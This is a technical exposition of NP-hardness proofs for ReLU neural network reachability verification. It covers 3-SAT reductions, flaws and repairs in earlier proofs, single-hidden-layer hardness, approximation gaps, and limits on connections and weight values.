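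The 2017 proof requires ε < 1/(m + 3), which is 1/11 here, so ε = 0.05 is allowed. The output specification then restricts each gadget's output to [0, 0.05] and y to [7.6, 8]. The input (½, ½, ½) gives gadget outputs of 0 and y = 8, so the answer to REACH is yes. The input (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) also meets the specification.

One direction of the reduction is sound, since a satisfying assignment always gives an input that meets the specifications. The step from such an input back to a satisfying assignment fails. This leaves a gap in the proof but is not evidence against the theorem, since a better gadget may close the gap.

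### Truth values as signs

Ruan and colleagues encode truth values differently in their 2018 proof, with a positive input standing for true and a negative one for false. Sälzer and Lange object that signs are not compatible with addition. The numbers −3 and −1 have the same sign, but adding 2 to each gives −1 and 1, which have different signs. If a clause node added up its inputs, a false literal with the value −3 could therefore outweigh a true one with the value 2.

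The network of Ruan and colleagues can use signs without this problem because it doesn't add positive numbers to negative ones. Its first hidden layer splits each input v into ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v). A clause node adds ReLU(v) for each literal X and ReLU(−v) for each literal ¬X. None of these numbers is negative, so they can't cancel, and the sum is positive exactly when at least one of the three numbers is.

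The proof still fails, for two other reasons. Ruan and colleagues study the range of w, which is minus the smallest clause sum. It is never positive, and it is 0 whenever some clause sum is 0. They state that the formula is satisfiable exactly when w cannot reach 0, that is, when no input makes any clause sum 0. But satisfiability only requires that *some* assignment make all clauses true. The four-variable example is satisfiable, yet the input (1, −1, 1, −1) makes its second clause false and gives w = 0.

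The other problem is the input 0. Its positive and negative parts are both 0, so the input (0, …, 0) gives w = 0 for every formula. To reduce all inputs to vectors of 1s and −1s, the proof replaces each input that is at least 0 with 1 and every other input with −1. This can change whether w is 0, contrary to the claim in the proof. In the example, it turns (0, 0, 0, 0), where w = 0, into (1, 1, 1, 1), where the clause sums are 3, 1 and 2 and w = −1.

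Taken literally, the criterion of 2018 therefore classifies every formula as unsatisfiable, whereas the reduction of 2017 treats every formula as satisfiable.

The network can stay the same if we instead ask whether some input makes every clause sum at least 1. If an assignment satisfies the formula, the corresponding vector of 1s and −1s is such an input. Conversely, given such an input, we set each variable to true if its input is positive and to false otherwise. Every clause then contains a literal whose ReLU term is positive, and that literal is true under this assignment. No input can contribute to both a variable and its negation, because ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v) are never both positive. This fails in the 2017 encoding, where X contributes x and ¬X contributes 1 − x, so the input ½ contributes to both.

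This also settles the optimisation problem that Ruan and colleagues wanted to classify. If the inputs range from −1 to 1, the smallest value of w is at most −1 for a satisfiable formula and exactly 0 for an unsatisfiable one. Computing this minimum with an error below ½ would therefore solve 3-SAT.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) gave a separate proof of hardness the year before the repairs of the 2017 gadget. The proof covers all "squashable" activation functions, roughly those that can be used to build a function that rises from one nearly constant level to another. ReLU is squashable because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) is 0 for x ≤ −1 and 1 for x ≥ 0. In this reduction, a true literal contributes at least 0.5 to its clause and the other two contribute at least −0.2 each, so a satisfied clause adds up to at least 0.1. The paper presents the 2017 theorem as a special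 case of its own.

### The repair with a tolerance

The extended version of 2021 keeps the gadget g and changes the range of permitted outputs. It now requires

ε/2 ≤ g(x) ≤ ε.

Near 0, g(x) is ε − x, which is at least ε/2 exactly when x ≤ ε/2. Near 1, g(x) is x − 1 + ε, which is at least ε/2 exactly when x ≥ 1 − ε/2. In the middle, g(x) is 0, which is no longer allowed. So an input passes if and only if it lies in [0, ε/2] or [1 − ε/2, 1].

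The inputs can still deviate slightly from 0 and 1, so the proof must show that these deviations cannot add up to a wrong answer. Write δ for ε/2 and round each input to the nearer of 0 and 1 to get an assignment. A literal that is true under this assignment has a value of at least 1 − δ, and a false one has a value of at most δ. The clause output is the smaller of 1 and the sum of the three values, so

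- a true clause has an output between 1 − δ and 1;
- a false clause has an output of at most 3δ.

If all m clauses are true, y is at least m(1 − δ). If at least one is false, y is at most (m − 1) + 3δ, because each of the others contributes at most 1. The two cases do not overlap as long as

(m − 1) + 3δ < m(1 − δ).

Subtracting m − 1 and adding mδ on both sides gives (m + 3)δ < 1, or

ε < 2/(m + 3).

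Under this condition, the output for a permitted input meets the output specification m(1 − ε/2) ≤ y ≤ m exactly when the input rounds to a satisfying assignment.

For the four-variable example, m = 3 and ε must be below ⅓. With ε = 0.2, the gadgets accept inputs that are at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. A satisfying assignment then gives y ≥ 3 · 0.9 = 2.7, and an assignment with a false clause gives y ≤ 2 + 0.3 = 2.3. The network attains 2.3 on the input (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 1), where the first clause outputs 0.3 and the other two output 1.

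For the formula with eight clauses, ε must be below 2/11, or about 0.18. With ε = 0.1, the specification requires y ≥ 8 · 0.95 = 7.6. Any permitted input rounds to an assignment that makes one clause false, so y is at most 7.15 and the answer is correctly no.

### The exact repair

Sälzer and Lange had found their own repair when the extended version appeared, and they note in their 2021 paper that the two differ. Their gadget accepts only 0 and 1 themselves:

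b(x) = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

with the requirement b(x) = 0. The two ReLU nodes are those of the small network in the previous section whose output was ½ only for x = 0 and x = 1. Their sum is |x − ½|, the distance of x from ½. The gadget therefore computes |x − ½| − ½, which equals −x for x below ½ and x − 1 otherwise. It is negative between 0 and 1, positive outside this range, and 0 only at the two ends.

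The complete reduction for a formula with n variables and m clauses is as follows.

1. Build the clause network with the output y.
2. For each input xᵢ, add a Boolean gadget with the output zᵢ = b(xᵢ).
3. Leave the inputs unrestricted.
4. Require zᵢ = 0 for every i, and y = m.

If an assignment satisfies the formula, set xᵢ to 1 for each true variable and to 0 for each false one. All the Boolean gadgets then output 0, and every clause outputs 1, so y = m.

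Conversely, suppose that some input x meets the output specification. Every zᵢ is then 0, so every xᵢ is 0 or 1 and x describes an assignment. No clause output can exceed 1, and the m outputs add up to m, so each is exactly 1. Each clause therefore has a true literal, and the assignment satisfies the formula.

The Boolean gadgets add five nodes per variable: two ReLU nodes, two identity nodes in the remaining hidden layers, and an output node. The second identity node only passes the value on, because the clause part of the network is deeper. The whole network has at most 5m + 5n + 1 nodes besides its inputs, and its weights and biases are −1, 0, ½, −½ and 1. The translation takes polynomial time, so REACH is NP-hard. It is also in NP by the activation pattern argument, so it is NP-complete.

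The network has 2n + m ReLU nodes, so the four-variable example has 11. The number of nodes grows with the size of the formula, as it must unless P = NP.

Bollig's 2026 lecture notes present the repaired proof, with the exact gadget and the same example formula. They first state the reduction for 0/1 inputs, using the condition "xᵢ = 0 or xᵢ = 1", and then replace this condition with the gadgets.

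### How the two repairs compare

The gadgets are more similar than they look. If ε = ½, the 2017 expression g(x) becomes ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½), which is |x − ½|. Sälzer and Lange's condition then requires g(x) to equal ε, the top of its permitted range. This requirement would have repaired the original gadget for smaller ε as well, because g(x) = ε holds only at x = 0 and x = 1 for any ε between 0 and ½.

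For ε = 0.2, the three conditions treat the same inputs as follows:

| x | g(x) | 2017: 0 ≤ g(x) ≤ 0.2 | 2021: 0.1 ≤ g(x) ≤ 0.2 | b(x) | exact: b(x) = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | accepted | accepted | 0 | accepted |
| 0.05 | 0.15 | accepted | accepted | −0.05 | rejected |
| 0.15 | 0.05 | accepted | rejected | −0.15 | rejected |
| 0.5 | 0 | accepted | rejected | −0.5 | rejected |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | accepted | accepted | −0.1 | rejected |
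| 1 | 0.2 | accepted | accepted | 0 | accepted |

The exact gadget makes the proof shorter because there are no deviations to add up and the constant ½ works for formulas of any length. In the other version, ε has to shrink as the formula grows, and for a thousand clauses it must be below 0.002.

This dependence on m comes from the relaxed condition on y, and we can avoid it by keeping the tolerance for the inputs but requiring y = m. With ε = ½, the gadgets accept inputs that are at most ¼ or at least ¾. A false clause then has an output of at most ¾, so y is at most m − ¼ and the specification rejects the input. A satisfying assignment still passes, since 0 and 1 are permitted inputs. The same ε therefore works for every formula.

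The relaxed condition helps when arithmetic is inexact. In the example with ε = 0.2, satisfying and failing inputs differ by at least 0.4 in y, so a small error in computing y would not change the answer. Each satisfying assignment also corresponds to a small box of solutions instead of the single point given by the exact gadget.

Rounding can make the exact gadget accept values it should reject. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, ½ − 10⁻²⁰ rounds to ½, so the gadget also accepts x = 10⁻²⁰. This is harmless here because such a small number cannot make a false clause true.

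*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) extends the construction to clauses of any length and uses it to produce 96 test problems for verification tools. A formula with n variables and m clauses becomes a network with m hidden neurons for the clauses and 2n for the gadgets that force the inputs to 0 or 1, so the four-variable example has 11 hidden neurons. An ordinary SAT solver can find the right answers to these problems, which makes it easy to spot a verification tool that gets one wrong.

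### Replacing the identity nodes

The hidden layers of this network contain both ReLU and identity nodes, while typical networks use the same activation function in all their hidden layers. Sälzer and Lange's 2021 paper left open whether similar results hold when the hidden layers contain only ReLU nodes. The journal version answers this question with a simple replacement.

Every number s satisfies

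s = ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s),

because one of the two terms is always 0. For s = 3 the right-hand side is 3 − 0, and for s = −2 it is 0 − 2. An identity node that computes s = c₁y₁ + … + cₖyₖ + b can therefore give way to two ReLU nodes. One has the same weights and bias and computes ReLU(s). The other has all their signs reversed and computes ReLU(−s). Wherever the identity node fed into a later node with weight w, the first ReLU node now does so with weight w and the second with weight −w. The later node receives

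w · ReLU(s) − w · ReLU(−s) = w · s,

exactly as before.

Applying this to every identity node in the hidden layers at most doubles the number of hidden nodes and leaves the depth, the function and the specifications unchanged. REACH is therefore NP-hard even if all hidden nodes are ReLU nodes and only the output layer uses the identity. Bollig includes this as a separate theorem.

A single ReLU node can replace each identity node for the literals and clause outputs, because these values are never negative when the inputs are 0 or 1. The Boolean gadgets need the pair of ReLU nodes because their values can be negative. At x = ½, the gadget's value is −½, and the network has to carry this value through the remaining hidden layers to the output. A single ReLU node would turn it into 0, the value that marks a valid input. The same would happen for every other x between 0 and 1, so unsatisfiable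 formulas would again become yes instances. With two nodes, ReLU(−½) = 0 and ReLU(½) = ½, and their difference is −½, so the output specification still rejects x = ½.

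## Cutting the network to one hidden layer and one output

The network in the previous section has three hidden layers and n + 1 outputs, one for each variable and one for the clauses. In their 2021 paper, Sälzer and Lange reduce it to one of each. In the journal version, the result is Theorem 4.1:

REACH is NP-hard for networks with a single hidden layer and a single output, even if both specifications are simple.

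A smaller depth is impossible unless P = NP, because reachability for a network without hidden layers is a linear program.

The proof modifies the earlier reduction by first merging the hidden layers into one, then combining the n + 1 outputs into a single number.

### Merging the layers

Most hidden nodes in the earlier network are identity nodes. With suitable weights and bias, the node after an identity node can compute the identity node's sum as part of its own.

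Take the clause ¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃. In the earlier network, identity nodes compute 1 − x₁ and 1 − x₃, and the ReLU node for the clause receives

1 − (1 − x₁) − x₂ − (1 − x₃) = x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1.

A ReLU node can receive the same number directly from the inputs, with weights 1, −1 and 1 and bias −1. In general, an unnegated variable gets weight −1, a negated variable gets weight 1, and a clause with k negated literals gets bias 1 − k. This makes the layer of literals unnecessary.

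The layer of clause outputs is also unnecessary. Its nodes compute 1 − ReLU(…), and the output node sums their values. The ReLU nodes can instead connect directly to the output node with weight −1, and the leftover constant m can move into the specification. The Boolean gadgets likewise shrink to their two ReLU nodes, which already take the inputs directly.

A merged clause node outputs 0 if the clause has a true literal, that is, if an unnegated variable is 1 or a negated one is 0. It outputs 1 if all its unnegated variables are 0 and all its negated ones are 1. Sälzer and Lange describe the inputs as "positively" and "negatively weighted". The positive weights in the merged node belong to the *negated* variables, so a reader who takes "positively weighted" to mean "unnegated" gets 0 and 1 the wrong way round.

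After this step the network has one hidden layer but still n + 1 outputs. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) credit Katz and colleagues with proving this case NP-hard.

### Combining the outputs

The earlier output specification had a condition for each of the n + 1 outputs. The new network adds everything up:

y = Σᵢ [ReLU(½ − xᵢ) + ReLU(xᵢ − ½)] − Σⱼ ReLU(1 − sⱼ(x)).

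The first sum runs over the n variables, and the bracket is |xᵢ − ½|. The second sum runs over the m clauses, and sⱼ(x) is the sum of the three literal values in clause j. The input specification is 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for every i, and the output specification is y = n/2. The hidden layer has 2n + m ReLU nodes.

A single condition is enough because each term has a maximum on the box. The distance |xᵢ − ½| is at most ½, with equality only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. A clause term −ReLU(1 − sⱼ) is at most 0, with equality only when sⱼ is at least 1. The total is therefore at most n/2, and it reaches n/2 only if every term is at its maximum.

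Suppose first that an assignment satisfies the formula. Set xᵢ to 1 for the true variables and 0 for the false ones. Every distance is then ½ and every clause contains a literal with value 1, so y = n/2.

Conversely, suppose that an input in the box gives y = n/2. Then every term has its largest value, so every xᵢ is 0 or 1 and every sⱼ is at least 1. The input therefore describes an assignment that satisfies every clause. A program can write down the network and the specifications in polynomial time, which completes the proof.

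For the four-variable formula of the previous section,

(X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₃) ∧ (¬X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ ¬X₃) ∧ (¬X₂ ∨ X₃ ∨ X₄),

the clause nodes are

- h₁ = ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

Together with the eight nodes for the distances, this makes 11 ReLU nodes. The required output is 4/2 = 2.

| x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | sum of distances | h₁, h₂, h₃ | y |
|---|---|---|---|
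| 0, 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0.6, 1, 0 | 1.6 | 0, 0, 0 | 1.6 |
| ½, ½, ½, ½ | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Only the first input meets the specification. The outputs for the second and third are 1 lower because a clause is false. In the last two rows, all the clause nodes output 0, but some inputs are too close to ½. The input (½, ½, ½, ½), which made the 2017 reduction fail, now has the lowest output in the table.

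Unlike the earlier reduction, this one needs the inputs restricted to the box. Outside it, a distance can exceed ½ and offset the penalty for a false clause. For example, (0, 0, 0, 2) makes the first clause false, but the distances add up to 3, so y is 3 − 1 = 2. Without the box, the reduction would therefore give a wrong yes for some unsatisfiable formulas. One has the eight clauses on X₁, X₂ and X₃ from the previous section and the clause X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₄. The input (0, 0, 0, 2) gives y = 2 there too, although no input in the box gives more than 1.

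### Variants of the condition

Since y never exceeds n/2 on the box, the specification y ≥ n/2 accepts the same inputs as y = n/2. The question then has the usual form of a safety check. Computing the maximum of a network with one hidden layer over a box is also NP-hard, because the maximum is n/2 exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

Some definitions also apply a ReLU to the output node, which makes the output max(0, y). This doesn't affect the result here, because n/2 is positive and so max(0, y) is at least n/2 exactly when y is. To extend their theorem to pure ReLU networks, Sälzer and Lange refer to replacing identity nodes with pairs of ReLU nodes. The hidden layer of this network has no identity nodes left, so it doesn't need that step.

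Froese, Grillo and Skutella prove the one-output case differently, by a reduction from a problem about dividing graphs. They describe the case as previously open, although the 2021 theorem had already settled it. Their result is stronger in that it covers every fixed input region that contains a small ball. Robustness questions often use such regions, for instance all images within a certain distance of a given one.

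Their argument for this uses networks without biases. Multiplying the input of such a network by a positive number multiplies every sum in it, and hence the output, by the same number. If an input has a positive output, the output therefore stays positive as we shrink the input towards 0, so every ball around 0 contains such an input. Suitable biases then move the ball to any place in the region. We can also scale up an input with a positive output until the output is at least 1. Without any restriction on the inputs, the network can therefore reach y > 0 exactly when it can reach y ≥ 1, so REACH is NP-hard for one hidden layer and one output even with no input specification and no biases.

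### A gap of 1

The proof of Theorem 4.1 shows that y stays below n/2 if the formula is unsatisfiable, but not by how much. If the maximum could come extremely close to n/2, the hardness might be an artefact of demanding an exact answer. In fact it cannot come close. If every clause contains three distinct variables and the formula is unsatisfiable, then

y ≤ n/2 − 1

for every input in the box.

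To prove this, take any input x in the box and round each xᵢ to the nearer of 0 and 1 (½ may go either way). Let δᵢ be the distance that xᵢ moves, which is at most ½. Then |xᵢ − ½| = ½ − δᵢ, so the distances add up to

n/2 − (δ₁ + … + δₙ).

The rounded input describes an assignment. The formula is unsatisfiable, so this assignment makes some clause false. Let X_p, X_q and X_r be the variables in that clause. All three literals are false after rounding, so each has the value 0 there. Before rounding, their values were δ_p, δ_q and δ_r. The clause node therefore outputs at least 1 − δ_p − δ_q − δ_r, and the other clause nodes output at least 0. Together this gives

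y ≤ n/2 − (δ₁ + … + δₙ) − 1 + δ_p + δ_q + δ_r.

Because the variables are distinct, the three positive δs also appear in the long sum with a minus sign, so they cancel. The remaining δs only lower the bound, which leaves at most n/2 − 1. Moving inputs away from 0 and 1 can reduce the penalty for a false clause, but the loss in distance is at least as large as that reduction.

The formula with eight clauses on three variables attains the bound, which is n/2 − 1 = ½ here. Every 0/1 input gives 3/2 − 1 = ½. The input (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) also gives ½, because all its clause nodes output 0 and its three distances are ⅙ each.

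The bound can fail if a clause repeats a variable. The formula

(X ∨ X ∨ X) ∧ (¬X ∨ ¬X ∨ ¬X)

is unsatisfiable, and n/2 − 1 is −½. But x = ⅓ gives y = ⅙, because a small move of x away from 0 changes the first clause three times as fast as it changes the distance. The gap below n/2 is only ⅓ in this case.

We can avoid such clauses without making 3-SAT easier. A clause that contains both a variable and its negation is always true, so we can delete it. Any other clause with a repeated variable is equivalent to a shorter one, which we can replace with clauses of three different variables by adding new variables. For example, X ∨ Y is equivalent to (X ∨ Y ∨ Z) ∧ (X ∨ Y ∨ ¬Z).

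### Approximate answers

Because of the gap, computing the maximum of a network with one hidden layer is NP-hard even if absolute errors below ½ are allowed. An algorithm that computes the maximum of y over the box with such an error also decides whether the formula is satisfiable, because its result is greater than n/2 − ½ if the formula is satisfiable and less than n/2 − ½ otherwise.

The hardness does not depend on the number ½. If we multiply all the weights into the output node by 100, the gap becomes 100, so approximating the maximum with an error below 50 is still NP-hard. Approximating it within a constant *factor* is NP-hard too. To show this, we keep the original weights and give the output node the bias −(n/2 − 1). The maximum is then exactly 1 for a satisfiable formula and at most 0 for an unsatisfiable one. An algorithm that always returned at least a hundredth of a positive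 maximum, and never more than the maximum, would return a positive number only for satisfiable formulas. The same holds for every other constant factor.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that approximating a network's maximum output within any factor is NP-hard with one hidden layer, even when the inputs are unrestricted. The proof starts from the problem of finding k mutually connected vertices in a graph, one of each of k colours. It builds a network with k inputs whose maximum is k + k(k − 1)/2 if such vertices exist and at least 1 lower otherwise.

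In the network of Theorem 4.1, the gap can remain 1 however many clauses are false. If we write each of the eight clauses a hundred times, every assignment makes a hundred clauses false, so the 0/1 inputs give y = 3/2 − 100. But (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) still gives ½, because all the clause nodes output 0 at that input.

Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, uses a related network whose gap does grow. Apart from a constant and a factor of 3, it differs from this one only in the weight of |xᵢ − ½|, which is now dᵢ, the number of times Xᵢ occurs in the formula. Moving xᵢ by δᵢ then costs dᵢδᵢ, which is at least as much as it can save in all the false clauses together. By the same rounding argument, the maximum is exactly

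3m/2 − u,

where u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment makes false. For the eight clauses written a hundred times, u is 100, and so is the gap.

The hardness does not depend on precisely chosen weights, because the gap can be made large enough to withstand a little random noise. Soltanalian adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias. The combined effect of the noise can grow in proportion to the number of clauses, m, so it can exceed a gap of 1 in a large network. But it is NP-hard even to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment makes at least a tenth of the clauses false. For these formulas the gap also grows in proportion to m, and the noise changes the correct answer with probability at most e^(−m/8).

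It follows that no exact verifier runs in polynomial expected time on the noisy versions of every network, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. Soltanalian compares the two kinds of gap experimentally by combining up to 128 copies of a small network and measuring how much noise a certificate based on the sizes of the changes can tolerate in half of all cases. This noise level stays close to 0.0011 when the gap grows with the number of copies, but falls from about 0.0012 to 0.0000085 when only one copy contributes to the gap.

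### When the question is a linear program

In the network of Theorem 4.1, the 2n distance nodes have weight 1 into the output and the m clause nodes have weight −1. These signs matter because if all the weights from the hidden layer into the output are at least 0, y is convex, as in the first section, and finding an input whose output is *below* a bound is a linear program.

The second three-node network of the first section, which approximates the larger of its two inputs, is an example. If both inputs lie between 0 and 10 and the first is at least 5, can the output be 5 or less? To find out, we treat h₁, h₂ and h₃ as variables and solve the following problem:

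- minimise 0.24h₁ + 0.84h₂ + 0.97h₃ + 0.07
- subject to h₁ ≥ 0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂ and h₁ ≥ 0
- h₂ ≥ −0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂ and h₂ ≥ 0
- h₃ ≥ 1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂ and h₃ ≥ 0
- 5 ≤ x₁ ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 10.

All of these conditions are linear. They require each h to be *at least* the ReLU of its sum, while in the network the two are equal. If a solution contains an h that is too large, we can lower it to the correct value without raising the total, because the weight of h is not negative. The linear program therefore has the same minimum as the network. This minimum is 5.032, at x₁ = x₂ = 5, so the answer is no. The program needs no activation pattern, so we don't have to search through up to 2ᵏ patterns.

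The method also works for deeper networks if all the weights after the first hidden layer are nonnegative. *Input convex neural networks as surrogates in mathematical optimisation* (2026) explains why such networks are convex. A sum of convex functions with nonnegative weights is convex, and applying a ReLU keeps it convex because ReLU is convex and never decreases. The weights in the first hidden layer may have any sign because they combine the inputs, which are linear functions. For the same reason, later layers may also take the inputs directly, with weights of any sign.

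*Input Convex Neural Networks* (2016) notes that minimising the output of an input convex network is a linear program, but recommends faster approximate methods in practice. *ICNN-enhanced 2SP* (2025) writes out this program, with two inequalities for each ReLU node, and builds trained input convex networks into larger planning problems.

The argument fails if we ask for an output *above* a bound. In the three-node example, the inequalities allow h₁ = 1,000, which alone adds 240 to the output, although the true output never exceeds 10.853 when both inputs lie between 0 and 10. The first section found this maximum by checking the four corners of the box, but a box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners. A later section shows that maximising a convex network is NP-hard even with one hidden layer.

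For a question of the form y ≥ b, the harmless output weights are the negative ones, since multiplying the inequality by −1 turns it into the easy question. In the network of Theorem 4.1, these are the weights of the clause nodes. Without the distance nodes, the question would be whether all the clause terms can be 0, which is a linear program that is always solved by setting every input to ½. The problem with only the distance nodes is no harder, because every corner of the box gives n/2. The reduction needs both kinds of node because a solution must be a corner at which all the clause terms are 0.

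## Limiting the connections and the weight values

Theorem 4.1 limits the number of hidden layers and outputs, but not the number of connections. Each clause node is connected to three inputs, and the output node is connected to all 2n + m hidden nodes. Sälzer and Lange also ask whether REACH becomes easier when nodes have few connections or the network uses only a few different weights. Four more theorems show that it stays NP-hard under several such limits. In each case, the difficulty then comes from another part of the network or from the specifications.

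A weight of 0 has the same effect as a missing connection, so "inputs of a node" here means inputs with a non-zero weight.

### ReLU nodes with one input

Theorem 4.2 limits only the ReLU nodes:

REACH is NP-hard for networks in which every ReLU node has at most one input, even if both specifications are simple.

The clause nodes of the earlier networks break this limit because they apply a ReLU to a sum of three literals. The new network leaves out that ReLU. For each clause, an output node adds the three literal values, and the output specification requires the sum to be at least 1. These requirements are the 0-or-1 inequalities from the first section.

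Each clause now has its own output and its own condition, so it no longer needs the cap at 1.

The ReLU nodes only have to keep the inputs at 0 or 1. The Boolean gadget b(x) = |x − ½| − ½ contains two of them, and each reads only x. One last output adds up the gadgets, and the specification requires this sum to be 0. For the four-variable formula of the previous sections, the outputs are

- y₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃
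- y₂ = (1 − x₁) + x₂ + (1 − x₃)
- y₃ = (1 − x₂) + x₃ + x₄
- z = b(x₁) + b(x₂) + b(x₃) + b(x₄)

with the conditions y₁, y₂, y₃ ≥ 1 and z = 0. The satisfying assignment (0, 1, 0, 1) gives 1, 3, 1 and z = 0. The input (1, 0, 1, 0) fails because y₂ = 0, and (½, ½, ½, ½) fails because z = −2.

The published proof mistakenly leaves the inputs unrestricted. The gadget is negative between 0 and 1 and positive outside this range, so the gadgets of different variables can cancel. For example, the unsatisfiable formula from the previous section has all eight clauses on X₁, X₂ and X₃ and the clause X₁ ∨ X₂ ∨ X₄. The input (½, ½, ½, 5/2) gives three gadgets the value −½ and the fourth the value 3/2, so z = 0. The first eight clauses add up to 3/2 each and the last one to 7/2, so the specification accepts this input. Restricting the inputs to [0, 1] repairs the proof, because then no gadget is positive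 and z is 0 only if every gadget is 0.

### Where the difficulty goes

Theorem 4.2 is weaker than it looks, because identity nodes may still have any number of inputs. We can split a ReLU node with many inputs into an identity node that computes the sum and a ReLU node whose only input is this sum, with weight 1. If we do this to the clause nodes of Theorem 4.1, we get a network with two hidden layers and one output in which every ReLU node has one input.

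The construction of Sälzer and Lange does more than this, because its ReLU nodes effectively read the inputs of the network directly. In that case several outputs are necessary, unless P = NP. With a single output, the network would compute

y = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ) + b,

where each fᵢ depends on only one input. On a bounded box, we can find the smallest and largest value of each fᵢ by checking the two ends of its interval and the points where a ReLU node switches on or off. The output then takes every value between the sum of the smallest values and the sum of the largest, so answering the reachability question takes little more than addition. The clauses are what ties the variables together. If no ReLU node does this, the m conditions on the outputs have to.

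Sälzer and Lange note that their construction does not carry over to networks of ReLU nodes alone, because an identity node that adds three literals would turn into ReLU nodes with three inputs. This is a real obstacle only if the output nodes must be ReLU nodes too. As long as the output layer may use the identity, the hidden layer can do without it, since

x = ½ + ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(½ − x).

The output nodes can therefore compute every literal from the 2n ReLU nodes that the Boolean gadgets already contain.

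### At most two inputs for every node

Theorem 4.3 limits all the nodes:

REACH is NP-hard for networks without identity nodes in which every node has at most two inputs, even if both specifications are simple.

A clause with three literals now needs several nodes. For literal values p, q and r, the new clause gadget is

ReLU(1 − ReLU(ReLU(1 − p − q) − r)).

The innermost node outputs 1 if p and q are both 0, and 0 if at least one of them is 1. The middle node subtracts r, so it outputs 1 only if all three literals are false. The outer node turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1.

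| p, q, r | innermost node | middle node | clause output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gadget agrees with the earlier one not only for 0 and 1 but for all nonnegative literal values. If r is at least 0, then

ReLU(ReLU(a) − r) = ReLU(a − r)

for every number a, because both sides are 0 when a is negative. We can repeat the step for longer clauses, with one more layer for each additional literal.

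For the remaining nodes, Sälzer and Lange refer to the replacement of identity nodes with pairs of ReLU nodes, but this is not enough for two details.

The old output node added the outputs of all m clauses, so it had m inputs. We can replace it with a tree of nodes that each add two numbers. The clause outputs are never negative, so applying a ReLU to the sums does not change them. The tree has about log₂ m layers. More simply, we can drop the sum, make every clause an output of the network and require each output to be 1. This keeps the depth fixed.

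If the output nodes are ReLU nodes as well, the Boolean gadget can no longer output the negative values that mark inputs between 0 and 1 as invalid. We therefore leave out the constant −½ and require the output to be ½:

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) = ½.

The left-hand side is never negative, so a ReLU does not change it. With these two changes, every node in the network, including the output nodes, is a ReLU node with at most two inputs.

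If each node has only one input, reachability can be decided in polynomial time, so the problem is not NP-hard unless P = NP. Each output then depends on only one network input, through a chain of nodes. Every node in the chain multiplies by a constant, adds a constant and perhaps applies a ReLU, so the output either never falls or never rises as the input grows. A simple condition on the output therefore restricts the input to an interval. We compute these intervals and check whether the intervals for each input share a point.

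With general output specifications, however, the problem is NP-hard even for one input per node. Suppose the outputs are

uᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ − ½) and vᵢ = ReLU(½ − xᵢ)

for every variable. The specification can require uᵢ + vᵢ = ½, which forces xᵢ to be 0 or 1. It can also express every clause as a linear inequality, since xᵢ = ½ + uᵢ − vᵢ. Each node has one input, and the specification does all the combining.

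### Three values for all weights and biases

The weights and biases in the first hardness proof are −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1. Sälzer and Lange anticipate the objection that real networks are unlikely to contain exactly this combination. Their answer is Theorem 4.7:

For any positive rational numbers c and d, REACH is NP-hard for networks whose weights and biases are all −c, 0 or d, even if both specifications are simple.

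For example, the three values could be −0.37, 0 and 5.2. The theorem also holds for any larger set that contains 0, a positive number and a negative number, because permitting more values only adds networks.

The main obstacle for the proof is that 1 might not be a permitted weight. Without it, a node cannot copy a number from the previous layer and can only multiply it by −c or d. The reduction therefore replaces the truth values 0 and 1 with numbers chosen to suit c and d. It gives each variable Xᵢ two inputs, xᵢ and x̄ᵢ, where x̄ᵢ represents the negation, and uses five kinds of gadget.

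**Fixing the inputs.** For each variable, the network computes

d − c·ReLU(−cx) − c·ReLU(dx).

This equals d at x = 0 and falls on both sides. For negative x it is d + c²x, which is 0 at x = −d/c². For positive x it is d − cdx, which is 0 at x = 1/c. The output specification requires the value 0, so x must be 1/c, which stands for true, or −d/c², which stands for false.

**Pairing.** A second gadget computes −cx − cx̄. It is 0 exactly when x̄ = −x, and the output specification requires this too.

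**Normalising.** The numbers for true and false usually have different absolute values, and x̄ has the opposite sign from x. Two gadgets bring all the literals to the same scale:

- for the literal X: −c·(d − c·ReLU(−cx))
- for the literal ¬X: −c·ReLU(c²x̄)

Each formula gives −cd if its literal is true and 0 if it is false. For instance, if X is false, then x = −d/c² and the ReLU in the first formula outputs d/c, so the bracket is d − d = 0. The second formula gives −cd because x̄ = d/c².

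**Clauses.** Let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the three normalised values. If c is at least 1, the clause gadget computes

dc⁴ − c·ReLU(dc² + c²(r₁ + r₂ + r₃)).

If all three literals are false, the ReLU node outputs dc² and the clause output is dc⁴ − dc³. Each true literal lowers the sum inside the ReLU by dc³, which is at least dc², so one true literal is enough to make the ReLU node output 0 and the clause output dc⁴.

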